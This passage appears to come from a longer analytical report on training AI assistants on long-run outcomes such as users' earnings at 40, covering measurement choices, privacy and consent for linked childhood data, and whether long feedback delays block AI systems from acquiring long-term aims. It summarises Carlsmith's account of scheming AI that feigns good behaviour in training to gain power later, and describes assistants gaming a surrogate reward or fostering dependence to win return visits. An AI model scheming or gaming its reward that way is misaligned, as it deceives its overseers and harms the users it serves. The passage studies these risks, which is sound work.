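If a system were trained on its users' earnings at 40, a parent who stays at home with small children would count as a failure. Any other single measure would misjudge some people too. Denton and colleagues note that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures, and want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. Mitchell and colleagues add that existing psychological measures lean towards Western ideas.

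A common suggestion is to combine several measures. This is better than relying on earnings alone, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give income relative to friendship. Every training method seems to involve such a choice. A company that rewards thumbs-up ratings has also decided what matters, probably with less thought. This is a good reason to publish what a system is trained for, but it doesn't show that a company should choose the aims of a child's life.

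An outcome can also be good for users only because it's bad for others. Suppose the assistant helps its users win university places that would otherwise have gone to other children. At 40 the users earn more and the others earn less, and the country may be no richer. A randomised experiment would count both the users' gain and the others' loss as part of the assistant's benefit.

### Tax records and a child's conversations

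To find out from people's earnings which hints had worked, developers would have to keep what a girl typed at 12 and link it to her income at 40. Her parents would have given permission, but she might well object as an adult.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for consent repeatedly instead of once and using techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random errors to each person's data before it leaves their device. The errors protect individuals, but the experiment would then need even more people than the hundreds of thousands it already requires. Anderson and colleagues would collect as little data as possible from people who agree to it. They argue that the measures companies use now also shape people's lives, and that nobody checks the results. Their argument is a good reason to collect some follow-up data, but a weaker one for keeping records on someone from school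 to middle age.

How much privacy people lose depends on whether developers want to compare versions of an assistant or train one. To find out which of two versions led to higher earnings, they could send the tax office a list of who had each version and get back two averages with margins of error, and nobody would need to see a conversation. Training needs much more personal data, because it has to connect particular replies with particular people's later lives.

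This is one reason to measure long-run effects without training on them. Another is that people can examine the result before acting on it. If version B raised its users' earnings, the builders could check what jobs those users had taken. They might find that the gain came from jobs in banking and reject it, whereas automatic training would reinforce it.

Choosing between versions of an assistant by their measured results is, to some extent, training by hand, and a company that did it every month could drift into the same trouble as one that trained on those results directly. But if the result is users' earnings at 40, the builders get only three corrections in a century, which is very weak pressure. The drawback of choosing by hand is slower improvement, since the assistant gets better only as fast as people can understand the results. For earnings at 40, the wait for results already causes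 most of that slowness.

The case for training is stronger for outcomes that arrive within weeks. An adult who chose a coaching mode can say a month later whether it helped, and can leave if it didn't. Developers can also correct a mistake while the same people are still using the product.

### Does the delay protect people?

If it takes 28 years to find out how a life went, nobody can use ordinary trial and error to train a system to be good at steering people over that time. This may seem to be one advantage of the delay.

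Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might pretend to be well behaved during training in order to gain power later. To train a model to maximise a company's profit over a year, developers could let it act for a year, reward it according to the profit and start again. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor strategy because "there isn't enough time" for many such rounds. An *episode* is roughly the period over which an action's consequences can affect later training. He also notes that training with month-long episodes puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything that happens after the month.

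So the delay blocks the most direct way for a system to acquire long-term aims, and 28-year episodes block it much more firmly than the one-year episodes in his example. But he also describes other ways a system could acquire them.

Developers can reward behaviour now based on whether they think it will lead to the result they want later, for example by using a surrogate index as the reward. The assistant might then learn to aim for the later result, such as high earnings at 40, or it might learn only to produce whatever scores well on the index, the failure seen in the examples of leaked exams and weekly notifications. Carlsmith leaves open which of these would happen.

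He also thinks that training a model on forecasts could give it the wrong long-term aim more easily than training it on real consequences would. A developer may be able to judge that a model's behaviour will make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm outsiders. A reward based on what happened could take that harm into account. Similarly, an index of school results might rise equally for an assistant that makes children capable and for one that makes them anxious to win. The children's later earnings alone might not distinguish the two assistants, but a fuller record of the children's lives at 40 probably would.

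Developers can also give an AI system a long-term goal without 28-year training data. They can build an agent from a trained language model and put the goal in its instructions, such as helping a user have a successful career. The model may have learned to plan from much shorter tasks, but it is unclear whether it could plan well over decades.

Carlsmith also suspects that models trained on longer episodes are somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because they get used to thinking about distant consequences. He calls part of this a hazy intuition and isn't sure how to justify it. If he is right, training on outcomes after a month or a year would carry some of this risk, even without training on outcomes decades later.

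A system can also have long-term effects without having long-term aims. Suppose training rewards a study assistant whenever a pupil comes back the next day. The assistant may learn to give answers a little too readily because pupils return for them, even if it represents nothing about their adult lives. A pupil who uses it every school day for six years may grow up less able to work alone, and the decades-long delay in feedback about her life would not prevent that harm.
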